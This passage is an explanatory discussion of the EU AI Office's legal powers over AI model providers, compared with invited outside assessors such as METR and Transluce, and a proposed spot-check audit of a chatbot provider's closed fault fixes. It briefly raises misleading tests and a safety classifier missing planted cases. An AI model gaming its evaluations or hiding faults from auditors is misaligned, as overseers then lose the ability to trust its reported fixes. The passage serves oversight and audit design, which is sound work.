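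The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had stronger powers since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can then ask the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can impose fines. Voluntary assessors such as METR and Transluce have none of these powers. They need an invitation, and a company that dislikes their conclusions can decline to invite them again.

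The Commission also decides what to publish from its own inquiries, although it has to protect trade secrets. But even with legal power, it may not know where to look. It needs specialists who can recognise a misleading test, and many of them work for the companies or for the small group of assessors that the companies invite. The extent of its powers is also less clear when a model is for internal use only. For now, embedded assessors are probably more likely to notice a problem, while the AI Office is better placed to make a company act on it. The two would complement each other if assessors could send unredacted findings to the office as well as to a company's board.

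None of these arrangements requires an outsider to check ordinary repairs, although doing so would be comparatively easy. A reviewer of the chatbot could pick five closed entries from the provider's plan, reproduce each fault on a saved copy of the old system and rerun the closure test on the current one. For the painkiller fault, the reviewer would also need the monitoring records from the original closure test and a new set of planted cases to measure what the classifier missed. The provider should not know in advance which entries the reviewer will choose.
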